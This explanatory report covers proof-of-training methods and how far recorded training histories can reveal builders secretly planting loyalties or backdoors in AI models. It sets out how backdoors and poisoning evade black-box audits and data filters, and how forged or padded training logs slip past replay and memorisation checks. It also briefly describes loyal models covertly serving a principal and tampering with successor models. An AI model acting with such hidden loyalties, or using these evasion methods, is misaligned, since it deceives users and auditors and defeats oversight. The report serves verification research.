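# Proof of training: how far an AI's recorded origins can show whether its builders tampered with its values

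## What it means to prove how an AI was trained

Proof of training is any method the builder of an AI model can use to show others what data and procedures produced it. It matters because, if people are to give an AI great authority, those outside the company that built it need a way to check whether the builders made it secretly loyal to themselves.

AI companies are already handing authority to AI agents, starting with their own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects what the companies had disclosed. At Anthropic, AI agents write more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase, and the share of research and development work they lead rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity each week, and staff read about 50 of them. These agents help build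 their successors, so anything the builders hid in one model could pass to the next.

### Secret loyalty, and why the builder is the hard case

The 2026 paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, when nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a government, a company or a single executive. A summary of the same work, *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose. Value tampering is a broader term for deliberately and secretly training or altering a model to pursue aims its builders have not disclosed.

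Loyalties differ in how often they activate and in how much freedom the model has when they do. A backdoor is at the narrow end. It is a planted behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as a password that makes the model insert one fixed flaw into a program. At the broad end, the model looks for a chance to help its principal in every interaction and chooses its own means. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes how the broad kind could become a catastrophe: once AI systems do nearly all AI research, a loyal model tampers with the development of later models so that they share its loyalty.

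The closest public case to this kind of tampering is ambiguous. In July 2025, observers found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger deliberately planted narrow loyalties in models, and auditors who could only question the models failed to tell them from clean ones. If questioning a finished model reveals so little, it makes sense to examine its provenance, meaning the data, code, settings, randomness and computation that produced it.

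Provenance records work quite well against intruders. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rate foreign states as the most likely attackers. An outsider who spreads poisoned text across the web cannot control whether it gets through the builder's filters or has the intended effect. Company executives face weaker obstacles. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews.

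Defences against an intruder mostly compare the model with the builder's own records and look for a mismatch, such as a checksum that no longer matches or a saved copy that performs worse than expected from the log. A dishonest builder produces both the model and the records, so there may be no mismatch to find unless someone else holds part of the evidence.

### A training run, step by step

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to estimate which token (a word or part of a word) comes next in a text. Open-1B, a small model that the company Gensyn built so that outsiders could check its training, has 1.61 billion weights. They start as random numbers, which a generator produces from a short value called the seed.

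Training then repeats one step a great many times. The program takes the next batch of examples and computes the loss, a measure of how badly the current weights predict that batch. It works out the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Then it moves every weight slightly the other way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

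Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that the builder chooses. If a weight is 0.500, its gradient 0.2 and the learning rate 0.01, the new weight is 0.498. Most builders use a version of this rule that also keeps running averages of past gradients, so a training record has to include those averages for anyone to repeat a step from it.

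Training can be checked because, as the formula shows, the new weights depend only on the old weights, the batch, the settings and the arithmetic. Anyone who has those can recompute the step. Builders also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, mainly so they can recover from crashes. A checker can start from a checkpoint in the middle of a run instead of from the beginning. Gensyn published a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

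Pretraining, the longest stage for most models, applies this step to an enormous amount of text. Post-training comes next and shapes most of the model's behavior. Builders first train the model on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Post-training is the obvious place for a builder to plant a loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne note that most post-training data comes from private sources, and they think companies probably vet it less strictly than pretraining text. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model writes much of the training data during training.

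### Why two runs of the same training differ

If a software publisher releases the source code and exact build instructions, a suspicious user can check for tampering by rebuilding the program and comparing the result with the published version byte by byte. Training an AI similarly turns data and code into weights, but repeating a training run usually produces slightly different weights, even if everyone was honest.

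The cause is rounding. Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and they round after each addition. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit format with the numbers 65504, −65504 and 1. Adding 65504 and −65504 first gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. If −65504 and 1 are added first, the exact answer is −65503, but the format's values in that range are 32 apart, so the computer rounds back to −65504. Adding 65504 then gives a total of 0 instead of 1, so the result depends on the order of the additions.

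A training step contains huge numbers of such sums, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits each one among many parallel units. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), the chip's circuits determine the order of additions within the smallest blocks. Software determines the order above that level, where a different library version or batch size can change it. Some programs let the parallel units add their results in whatever order the scheduler runs them, so even the same machine may produce different results each time. Badash and colleagues ran the same short multiplication on two Nvidia GPU models and got 0 on the L40S and 0.0020 on the A100. In training, each small difference feeds into the next step, and the runs diverge.

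Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish determinism from reproducibility, which people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine, and most training software offers a mode for that. It is reproducible, in their stricter sense, if it gives the same bits on different hardware. An outside checker usually needs reproducibility, since few outsiders have the same hardware as the builder. Engineers can achieve it by adding numbers in the same order on all hardware or, as *CertiSum* (2026) explains, by rounding each sum only at the end.

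Without such measures, the checker has to accept weights that are only close to the recorded ones, which leaves room for cheating. Badash and colleagues warn that a malicious provider could use the noise to hide imperceptible but harmful changes.

### Hashes, commitments and soundness

A record, exact or not, proves little if the builder can rewrite it later. Cryptographic hash functions can expose such changes with little computation. A hash function turns any file into a short value of fixed length. For example, the widely used SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. No one has published a way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a builder who publishes a data set's hash on Monday has no known way to change the data on Friday and still match it.

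A short published value of this kind is called a commitment because it fixes a piece of data without revealing it. If the value is a bare hash, though, outsiders who can guess the file can confirm their guess by hashing it and comparing the results. Builders can prevent this by mixing a secret random number into the file before hashing it.

Suppose a run has four batches, A, B, C and D. A Merkle tree commits the builder to all of them with one value. The builder hashes each batch to get a, b, c and d, hashes a and b together to get e, hashes c and d together to get f, and hashes e and f together to get the root, which it publishes. If someone later asks to see batch C, the builder hands over C along with d and e. The checker hashes C to get c, hashes c and d together to get f, hashes e and f together, and compares the result with the published root. Batches A, B and D stay private. For a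 million batches, the builder would hand over about twenty hashes along with the batch.

A hash chain arranges the same four batches in a line. The builder hashes A, then hashes that result together with B, then the new result with C, and so on. Replacing B would change every later link. The chain grows as training proceeds, so the builder can publish each link along the way to establish when each step entered the record.

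None of this shows that the builder trained on the committed data. Nor does it show that the data is harmless, since a poisoned file can be hashed just like a clean one. Showing that the training took place calls for a proof between two parties: the prover, who trained the model and makes claims about it, and the verifier, who checks them. A useful protocol nearly always accepts an honest prover's claim. It must also be sound, meaning that it rejects a false claim with high probability.

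Soundness takes more computation when the tampering is small. Suppose a prover falsified 100 steps out of a million and the verifier recomputes 1,000 steps at random. The chance of recomputing at least one false step is $1-(1-0.0001)^{1000}$, or about 9.5%. To raise that chance to 95%, the verifier would have to recompute about 30,000 steps.

### Four claims that a proof of training might establish

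A company that releases a model with a full account of how it made the model might say, "We can prove how we trained this." That could mean any of four things, and each can be false while the other three are true.

The origin claim is that these weights came from the declared run. Suppose the company trained one model in March and another in June, declared every input of both runs, and then attached the June record to the March weights. The origin claim would be false, and a verifier who studied the June record would be studying the history of a different model. This could happen even if the data were clean, nothing undeclared had affected the weights, and customers got the model they were promised.

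Exclusion means that nothing undeclared shaped the weights. Suppose a company declares a training run and hands over the checkpoint it began from, but doesn't disclose that it had earlier trained that checkpoint on pirated novels. Replaying the declared run gives exactly the right weights, and the novels don't instill any loyalty in the model, so only the exclusion claim is false. Something worse, such as a backdoor, could enter the same way. Banerjee and Aarne cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Exclusion is hard to prove because the verifier has to rule out every undeclared influence on the weights.

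Deployment is the claim that the model in use is the one the proof describes. A company could prove everything about one set of weights and run a different set for certain customers. Banerjee and Aarne use the term "model swap attack" for replacing legitimate weights with a separately trained, poisoned version, and they recommend checksums and signed checkpoints as the defence. These help protect a company from intruders but do much less for a customer who distrusts the company, because the company holds the signing key.

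The remaining claim, about content, is that the declared inputs carry no hidden loyalty. Suppose a company's training data includes a few hundred essays that it wrote to instil devotion to its chief executive, worded so that no reader would notice their purpose. The company declares the essays, commits to them, trains on them and serves exactly the model that results. The origin, exclusion and deployment claims are all true, but the model is secretly loyal. Recomputing the training run exactly will not reveal this, because the essays are part of the accurate record. Reading the data may not reveal it either. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer in which an AI judge, told exactly how the poisoning worked, still failed to filter out the poisoned examples.

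These four claims are the yardstick for every method that follows. A method can be excellent cryptography and still establish only one of them.

### Shavit's proposal for checking large training runs

The governance version of the problem goes back largely to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which examined how governments could verify that a company or a rival state was following agreed rules on large training runs. Shavit drew on nuclear inspection, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, much as the same chips can train a beneficial or a dangerous AI. Shavit treats the prover as a "covert adversary", one that breaks the rules only if it can still appear compliant. This description also fits a builder with a secret loyalty to hide fairly well.

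Under the proposal, software built into the chip would freeze it at random moments, copy the part of the model's weights in its memory and log a hash of that copy for inspectors to find. The timing has to be random, or the builder could load fake weights just before each snapshot. The builder would also keep a training transcript of every run: the data in order, the code, the settings, the random seeds and the checkpoints. When inspectors found a hash, the builder would have to produce the transcript that led to it. Shavit is betting that it would be very hard to construct a second, legitimate-looking transcript that ends in the same fragment of millions of weights. A register of chip owners would stop anyone from training on hardware that the inspectors did not know about.

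Inspectors could check only a sample of chips. If a randomly chosen chip holds evidence with probability $q$, the probability that $s$ inspections all miss is $(1-q)^s$. Shavit considers a run of about $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations by an owner of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Spread over a year, the run occupies 314 of them. If each of those 314 logs a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% would log one within a month, so $q$ is roughly 0.3%. About 770 inspections a year would then give a 90% chance of catching the run. Larger runs are easier to catch because they occupy more chips. A run about thirteen times the size would need 60 inspections for the same chance.

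Checking the transcript is the weak point, as Shavit acknowledges. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, expose the builder's data and produce slightly different weights. The builder might also forge a transcript that passes. To protect the data, Shavit suggests that the verifier rerun only short segments, on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. Shavit defines the task of ruling out forgery, calls it Proof-of-Training-Transcript, and leaves it unsolved. A sound protocol would have to make a convincing fake impractically expensive, even for a builder who knows the true history and will spend more than the original cost of training to hide it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still listed the verification of training data as an open problem.

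One partial defence is to make the builder commit to its data and settings before training starts, because nobody can fit a false history to a snapshot that does not exist yet. Shavit sees no obvious way to extend this to reinforcement learning, where the data appears only during the run.

Of the four claims, the scheme mainly addresses origin. The chip register and inspections also support exclusion, but only for large runs. The scheme doesn't cover small-scale training, including fine-tuning an existing large model, which may be enough to plant a loyalty. Shavit mentions deployment only in a footnote, suggesting that similar snapshots could verify the weights on chips that serve users. A verifier could check content by running tests on the transcript, for example to see whether the data includes code for cyberattacks, but someone has to know what to test for.

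Shavit borrowed the central step, rerunning short segments between checkpoints, from a technique that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for settling disputes over who owns a model. They called the technique proof-of-learning.

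## Proof-of-learning: replaying parts of a training log

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) addresses two kinds of dispute. In the first, somebody steals a trained model and claims to have made it. The real owner is the prover, and a court or other arbiter is the verifier. In the second, a company hires outside machines to do part of the training and wants to know that they computed what it paid for. The hired worker is the prover and the company is the verifier. Neither dispute involves a builder hiding something in its own model.

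Training a model produces a long series of intermediate weights, which a thief who takes only the finished model doesn't have. Jia and colleagues proposed using that history as proof that someone trained the model. They worried only about forgeries that took less computing than real training. If a thief has to do as much computing as the owner did, the theft has gained them nothing, and they call such a forgery "honest".

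### What the trainer saves and what the verifier checks

The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals. For every step, it records which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. It encrypts this log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes the signature with a timestamp. This stops a thief from copying the log and claiming to have published first. The trainer doesn't have to share any training data until the verifier asks for particular batches. It can't make up convenient batches then, because the hashes are already in the log.

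The verifier first checks the starting weights, because a log that begins partway through a model's history omits whatever came before. A statistical test compares each layer's weights with the random distribution the trainer claims to have used. In the experiments, one network failed the test after an average of seven training steps and another after a single step, when both still performed barely better than chance. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof, and so on back to a random start.

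This part of the scheme helps test the exclusion claim. A company that had secretly trained its starting checkpoint on pirated novels would fail the test and have to produce a log of the hidden stage. But the longer a chain of proofs is, the more likely the verifier is to reject it even if it is honest, because every log must be accepted. If the verifier accepts each honest log 95% of the time, independently of the others, it accepts an honest chain of five only 77% of the time.

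Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next, and picks out the largest movements in every epoch (one full pass through the training data). For each of these it loads the earlier checkpoint $W_t$, obtains the batches, checks their hashes and reruns the steps. It then compares its own result, $W'_{t+n}$, with the checkpoint in the log, $W_{t+n}$, where $n$ is the number of steps between checkpoints. The segment passes if

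$$d(W'_{t+n}, W_{t+n}) \le \delta$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance between two sets of weights and $\delta$ is the tolerance.

Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest steps because genuine training usually changes the weights a little at a time, while a log assembled with little computation will probably have a jump between two states that don't connect. In their tests on logs with one such jump, the jump was far larger than any genuine step, so checking only the largest step in each epoch found it. The same number of random checks would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

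The segments also have to belong to the submitted model. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) note in *SciCheck*, a recent descendant of the scheme, that the verifier should confirm that each segment starts from the weights where the previous one ended, and that the last one ends at the submitted model. Comparing hashes is enough to confirm this. Without this check, the origin claim could fail.

### How close a replay comes

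Jia and colleagues ran their main experiments on two image classifiers. They trained ResNet-20 on the CIFAR-10 data set, which has 50,000 small training pictures in 10 categories, and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of pictures in 100 categories. They trained each network for 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps.

The replay error is the distance between the replayed model and the original, divided by the distance between two models trained separately from different random starts. An error of 0 means an exact match, and an error of 1 means the replay came no closer than an unrelated model would. Replaying one step of ResNet-20 gave an error of about 0.001, but replaying the entire run with the same starting weights and batches gave 0.955. A verifier who repeated all 78,000 steps and compared only the final weights would therefore learn almost nothing. The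 deterministic mode of PyTorch, a widely used training library, lowered the error to 0.569 for ResNet-20, but it slowed training considerably and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point. It did not help with ResNet-50.

Verifiers therefore have to replay short stretches, and the length is a trade-off between storage and computation. Saving one checkpoint per epoch, which is already common practice, kept the error well below 1 and needed no extra storage. But the verifier then has to repeat the whole run to check a segment from every epoch. If the trainer instead saves a checkpoint every 12 steps and the verifier replays the five largest segments in each epoch, the verifier repeats 60 of the 390 steps in each epoch, or about 15% of the training. The trainer then has to store about 32 checkpoints per epoch.

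That is manageable for a small image classifier, but language models are much bigger. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) estimated the storage needed by *OVIG*, their system for checking outsourced post-training. Their estimate covers a million steps of training on 24.9 million of the roughly 4 billion weights in Qwen3-4B, an open language model. Keeping evidence at every step would take 90.6 tebibytes (a tebibyte is roughly a trillion bytes). Keeping it every 2,000 steps would take about 46 gibibytes, some 2,000 times less.

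### Why a false log looked expensive

A thief who has only the final weights needs a training history that leads to them. One approach is to work backwards, looking for earlier weights that a training step would turn into the present ones. No known formula finds these weights for a deep network, so the thief has to search numerically, and testing each guess takes a gradient calculation, about as much work as an ordinary training step. Jia and colleagues tried to reduce the work by taking fewer, larger steps backwards, but the errors quickly grew too large to pass verification. Their reconstructed history also didn't start from weights that look random, as it would have to.

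They conjectured that working backwards would always take at least as much computation as training, but they couldn't prove it. The conjecture covers only the computation needed to find a valid history, so it doesn't rule out a log full of false steps that the verifier accepts anyway.

### How many steps to replay

Suppose a log contains $k$ false steps, and the verifier replays each step with probability $p$, deciding separately for each one. It misses all the false steps with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of catching at least one is

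$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If the verifier replays a random tenth of the steps, the chance of replaying at least one false step is 10% if there is one, about 27% ($1-0.9^3$) if there are three, and about 95% if there are 29.

Nguyen and colleagues tested an equivalent formula on three kinds of small network, with at most about 500,000 weights, using logs in which part of the training had never happened. Their verifier replayed ten segments of each run. When 10% of the run was false, the formula predicted that at most 35% of logs would pass, and between 31% and 49% did, depending on the network. When 30% was false, only 2–4% passed, and when 50% was false, none did.

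Sampling works much less well against someone who tampers with a single segment. Nguyen and colleagues, who give planting a backdoor as an example motive, put the chance of catching this at between 1.5% and 12% for their runs. Small changes can matter. Su and colleagues tried to change a language model's prediction on ten chosen examples, tampering with 100 out of 10,000 steps for each. All ten attempts worked, and the model's ordinary accuracy barely changed.

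The formula holds only if the trainer commits to the whole log before learning which steps the verifier will replay, and if a false step fails when replayed. The second condition turned out to be the bigger problem.

### Why the guarantee did not hold

Critics published a way past the check in the same year as the original paper, but it worked only when the verifier used weak settings. In 2022, Fang, Jia and colleagues, including all seven of the scheme's original authors, reported a more serious weakness. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* showed that logs with no training behind them could pass and took almost no computation to produce. Some passed even when the verifier replayed every step ($p = 1$ in the formula above), so more checking would not have helped.

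The weakness was the tolerance for rounding differences. The verifier has to accept any result within $\delta$ of the logged one, including results that nobody computed. A smaller $\delta$ lets fewer false steps through, but if it is too small, the verifier starts rejecting honest trainers.

Nobody knows how to find the right tolerance. The noise varies with the hardware, the software and the stage of training, and no theory describes it well enough to predict how far an honest step might drift. Fang and colleagues proved that for any chosen rate of accepting honest steps, there is a smallest tolerance that achieves it, but they could not say how to calculate that tolerance or show that it would be tight enough to reject false steps. For some training runs, there may be no tolerance that would both accept honest steps and reject false ones.

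More recent measurements suggest that this problem also arises in practice. Nguyen and colleagues set their tolerance at ten times the largest error they saw in honest replays. For a network that sorted pictures of cats and dogs, the tolerance ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance the weights moved during a segment. One forged log passed even though the verifier checked a segment in which the last 15 of 50 steps had never taken place. The replayed weights differed from the logged weights by 58% of the distance moved during that segment, which was within the 65% tolerance.

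Longer segments make tampering harder to detect because the noise in honest training has more time to build up. Su and colleagues tried targeted tampering against a distance check modelled on proof-of-learning. With Qwen3-4B, no attempts succeeded when the check covered one step at a time, but 31% did with segments of 400 steps and all did at 2,000. The results varied a lot between models. For BERT, an older language model, the figure at 2,000 steps was only 11%, while for an image classifier it was already 60% at a single step. The long intervals that keep storage manageable can therefore make the check much easier to pass.

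The choice of which steps to replay was a second weakness. Fang and colleagues point out that checking part of a log is as good as checking all of it only if a false step anywhere guarantees a false step in the checked part. Nobody knows how to select such a part, other than by taking the whole log. Picking the steps with the largest movements doesn't work, because a dishonest trainer writes the log that reports those sizes. Random selection removes the trainer's influence, but the verifier then faces the odds in the formula again.

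Both groups have proposed better tolerances. Fang and colleagues scaled $\delta$ to the size of each update instead of fixing it for the whole run. In their tests, this rejected the forgeries known at the time and still accepted honest training, but they couldn't prove it was the best possible rule. Su and colleagues compare gradients instead of weights. They calculate the gradient at both the verifier's result and the logged checkpoint, then look at how the differences are spread across individual weights. This exposes large changes to a few weights, which a single overall distance could hide. They set the limits from honest replays on ten GPU models. The check caught all their tampering attempts at every segment length and wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest segments.

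These results are encouraging, but they cover only the attacks the researchers thought to try, as did the results for the original scheme in 2021. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their limits may not hold for substantially different models, software or hardware, and that the check covers only tampering that shows up in the gradients. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently prove a scheme of this kind robust, and recommended relying more on cryptographic commitments. Exact replay would remove the need for a tolerance, where the hardware and software allow it.

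Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) identified a further problem for the origin claim in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Different data can yield nearly the same update, so a log that replays within tolerance shows that the declared data could have produced the weights, but not that it did. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) produced valid logs that each left out only one example the model had trained on. They could do this for at least 98.8% of the training examples in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, but not for outliers. Data planted to instil a loyalty might therefore be harder to leave out if it looked unlike everything else. A builder who had to commit to the order of its data before training would have much less room to substitute other data afterwards.

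### When the builder is the one who tampered

If researchers solved all of these problems and could guarantee that a log was genuine, proof-of-learning would do its original jobs well. A company that hires workers to do its training chooses the data and settings, so any departure from them is a sign of cheating. When a builder proves its own training to outsiders, though, the builder has chosen the data and settings. The verifier can compare the computation with the builder's declared plan, but the plan itself may include the tampering.

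The argument about cost doesn't carry over either. Jia and colleagues required only that forging a log cost as much as training, because a thief would then have no reason to forge one. A builder trying to hide a secret loyalty might willingly pay for a second training run to produce a clean-looking history, which is why Shavit wanted forgery to be impractical even for someone prepared to spend more than the original cost.

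The builder may not need to forge anything. The company that trained on essays written to instil devotion to its chief executive did all the training, so it can keep an accurate log of the tampered run, and that log would pass. The verifier may even receive some of the essays among the batches it replays, but it only has to repeat the calculation, which doesn't depend on what the essays are for.

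## Proof-of-training-data: fixing the data order in advance

Proof-of-learning aims to show that somebody did the work of training a model. An outsider looking for a hidden loyalty also needs to know which data was used. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, called this problem proof-of-training-data and proposed a set of checks for it. They built on Shavit's plan for inspecting chips, which needed but lacked a way to rule out forged transcripts.

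### A stricter standard than proof-of-learning

The prover trains a model on a dataset $D^*$ and gets the final weights. It then reports a dataset $D$, its settings and its checkpoints, and the verifier accepts or rejects the report. Choi and colleagues require that

$$\Pr[\text{accept}] \ge 1-\delta_1 \ \text{ if } D = D^*, \qquad \Pr[\text{reject}] \ge 1-\delta_2 \ \text{ if } D \ne D^*$$

where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are both far below one half. The guarantee of rejection has to hold against every forgery that anyone could feasibly compute. Unlike proof-of-learning, this covers a builder who would pay for a whole second run to hide a loyalty.

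The definition leads to two requirements, uniqueness and faithfulness. Uniqueness means that the prover can't find a different dataset that would produce the same final weights through genuine training. An unrestricted prover can easily violate this by claiming that the "random" starting weights happened to equal the final ones, so no training was needed. Faithfulness means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that could not have come from training on the declared data.

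The checks are heuristics, and Choi and colleagues don't claim to have proved that they meet the definition. In the version they presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they dropped the names of the two requirements and instead listed four kinds of forgery that the checks should defeat, because the theory of deep learning is too undeveloped for a proof of security against every adversary. They accept that any check that needs much less computation than training will almost certainly miss a report that is false about only a few examples. They concentrated on forgeries that involve a substantial share of the data.

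### A seed made from the data

A forger who can choose the starting weights can pick ones close to the finished model's, and statistical tests for randomness are too loose to rule this out. A forger who knows the weights at some step can also design a batch of examples whose gradient pushes them in any chosen direction, and can sometimes do this just by rearranging ordinary examples.

Choi and colleagues take these choices away by computing the random seed from the data:

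$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_a$ are all the examples in the dataset, $H$ is a hash function, $\circ$ means joining values end to end, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a number the prover picks. The prover hashes every example, joins the hashes, appends $s_{\text{rand}}$ and hashes the result to get the seed. Public generators then turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the examples. The prover sets aside the last examples in that order as a validation set, which the model never trains on. A verifier who has the hashes can recompute the seed and check that the starting weights and the order match it.

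Suppose a company trained on essays praising its chief executive and wants to claim it trained on recipes instead. Changing even one letter of an example changes its hash, which changes the seed. The new seed gives different starting weights and puts all the other examples in a new order, and the company's real checkpoints match neither. The company also can't design recipes that would bring the weights back to those checkpoints. It would need to know the weights at the step where each recipe is used, but those weights depend on the order of the examples, which depends on the recipes.

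The company could still train on the recipes in their new order and hope to end up near the old weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud argue informally that this is hopeless for most deep networks. Swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, rearranges a model's weights without changing its behaviour. A layer of only 10 units has 3,628,800 such arrangements, and a random start is equally likely to lead to any of them. The argument fails for linear models, where nearly every start leads to about the same weights. For deep networks, it rests on an assumption that nobody has proved. It also doesn't cover post-training, which starts from an existing model instead of random weights.

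### How much choice the extra number leaves

The number $s_{\text{rand}}$ lets a builder repeat an experiment with a different seed. It has 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possible values, and the builder can try them before training and keep the one that gives the data order it likes best. It might want certain examples to come late in the run, for instance, because models memorise later examples more strongly, as Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025).

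Each example has a 1 in 100 chance of landing in the last 1% of the order, so four chosen examples all land there in about one seed out of 100 million. The builder could easily find such a seed among 4.3 billion seeds. For 250 chosen examples the chance is 1 in $10^{500}$, so searching would not help.

The builder is limited by how many seeds it has the resources to try, though, rather than by the size of the number. The formula takes the examples in whatever order the builder first lists them, so swapping two entries gives a new seed, as does adding a space to one document. A verifier could remove this freedom by choosing the number itself after the builder has committed to the data. The verifier would then also know how many seeds the builder had requested, which would make it harder for the builder to train several models and declare only the most convenient one.

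Small datasets need more care because a builder could search for a seed that produces the order it wants. Ten examples have only about 3.6 million possible orders, so a builder with 4.3 billion seeds to choose from could get any of them. A builder whose data arrives in stages may compute a fresh seed for each stage, but only if every stage is large enough to make this search impractical.

### The memorisation test

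The seed determines the order in which training should have happened. The verifier still has to check that the checkpoints came from training in that order, and replaying every segment would cost as much as the original run. Choi and colleagues found a much cheaper check that a verifier can apply to every segment. It works because a model fits best the data it has just seen. They measure how much better the weights $W$ fit an example $d$ than they fit the validation set $D_v$:

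$$M(d, W) = \operatorname*{mean}_{d' \in D_v} L(d', W) - L(d, W)$$

where $L$ is the loss. Say that at one checkpoint the average loss on the validation set is 3.34 and the loss on a particular example is 3.32, so $M$ is 0.02. The model then trains on a segment that includes the example. At the next checkpoint the validation average is 3.30 and the loss on the example is 3.10, so $M$ is now 0.20, a rise of 0.18. An example from elsewhere in the run would have improved only about as much as the validation set, and its $M$ would have barely moved.

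Results for single examples are noisy, so the verifier tests many. If 100 examples come from the latest segment, well over half of them should show a larger rise than the median training example. If they come from random points in the run, each has an even chance of doing so, and there is about a 0.2% chance that 65 or more will. The test can confirm that examples belong to a segment, but not their order within it. A builder that saves checkpoints far apart therefore keeps some freedom to rearrange the data between them, unless the verifier replays that segment.

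The main experiments used the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The team trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, slightly less than one full pass through the data, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the model had memorised each segment best at the checkpoint immediately after it. When the team tested the same checkpoints against a different data order, the pattern disappeared.

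They also studied three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, because the research group EleutherAI had published the exact order of their training data. The effect was clearer in the larger models. It weakened towards the end of training, when builders usually lower the learning rate, but was still present in the last few checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model. Later evidence suggests it persists in bigger models. Kuditipudi and colleagues examined more than 40 models that other developers had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six, they found a trace of the original data order so strong that it would arise by chance less than about once in 100 million tries.

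Testing 1% of the data was usually enough. For each segment, the verifier computes four sets of losses, each on a 1% sample, and computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same example. The total is $4 \times 1\% \times \tfrac{1}{3}$, or about 1.3% of the compute used for training. Hashing the data and replaying suspicious segments take additional compute.

### Joined runs, invented checkpoints and omitted data

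A builder could hide part of a model's training by training two models, A and B, and reporting A's early checkpoints followed by B's late ones. The finished model comes from B, but the verifier never learns what data B trained on early in its run. Choi and colleagues joined two GPT-2 runs in this way after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped at the join, which would lead a verifier to replay that segment. The memorisation test exposed the join without any replay. A genuine checkpoint still fits data from the last several segments slightly better than it fits unseen text, but B's checkpoints showed no trace of A's recent training data.

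The forger can smooth out the jump by inventing checkpoints in between, each a weighted average of A's last weights and B's first. With carefully chosen averages, even the validation loss curve looked normal. But nobody had trained these checkpoints on the data declared for their segments, so the usual peak in memorisation was missing. A more careful forger could briefly train each invented checkpoint on its declared data, but that would move the weights further, which might itself look suspicious.

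Omitted data calls for a different calculation. A company might, for example, claim to have trained on safety examples that it actually left out. The verifier finds the value of the rise in $M$ that 10% of validation examples fall below. If the model really trained on a whole segment, far fewer of the segment's examples should fall below it, perhaps 1%. If the company left out half of them, the omitted half would behave like validation examples, and the figure would be about 5.5%. Dividing by the validation figure gives an upper limit on the share omitted:

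$$\lambda = \frac{\text{share of the segment below the cut-off}}{\text{share of the validation set below the cut-off}}$$

In this example, $\lambda$ is 0.1 for the honest segment and 0.55 for the other, so the verifier could conclude that the honest company had left out at most 10%.

The team omitted 5%, 50% and 95% of the data from a GPT-2 segment, and the method consistently distinguished even the 5% omission from honest training. It also worked on the two larger Pythia models, but on the smallest one the upper limit was too loose to be useful. A high value of $\lambda$ doesn't prove that data is missing, so the verifier has to replay the segment to check.

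### Why added data escapes

A builder who wanted to plant a loyalty would most likely add data, and the memorisation test can't detect additions. Suppose the company declares everything it trained on except the essays about its chief executive, and computes the seed without them. It begins from the correct starting weights and trains on the declared examples in the correct order, but inserts the essays between them. The model still memorises every declared segment as it would have without the essays. The verifier could detect the essays only by measuring the model's loss on them, but doesn't have them.

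The team confirmed this on GPT-2 by adding data to one of the 18 segments, either 50% more as web text or 5% more as computer code. The memorisation test showed no difference in either case. But the weights moved noticeably further than in neighbouring segments, so a verifier would know where to look, and replaying the declared data gave weights that clearly differed from the reported ones.

A builder could try to hide the extra movement by dropping an equal number of declared examples, though the test for omissions might catch this. It could also spread the additions evenly over the whole run so that no segment stands out, but then almost any segment the verifier replays will contain some of them.

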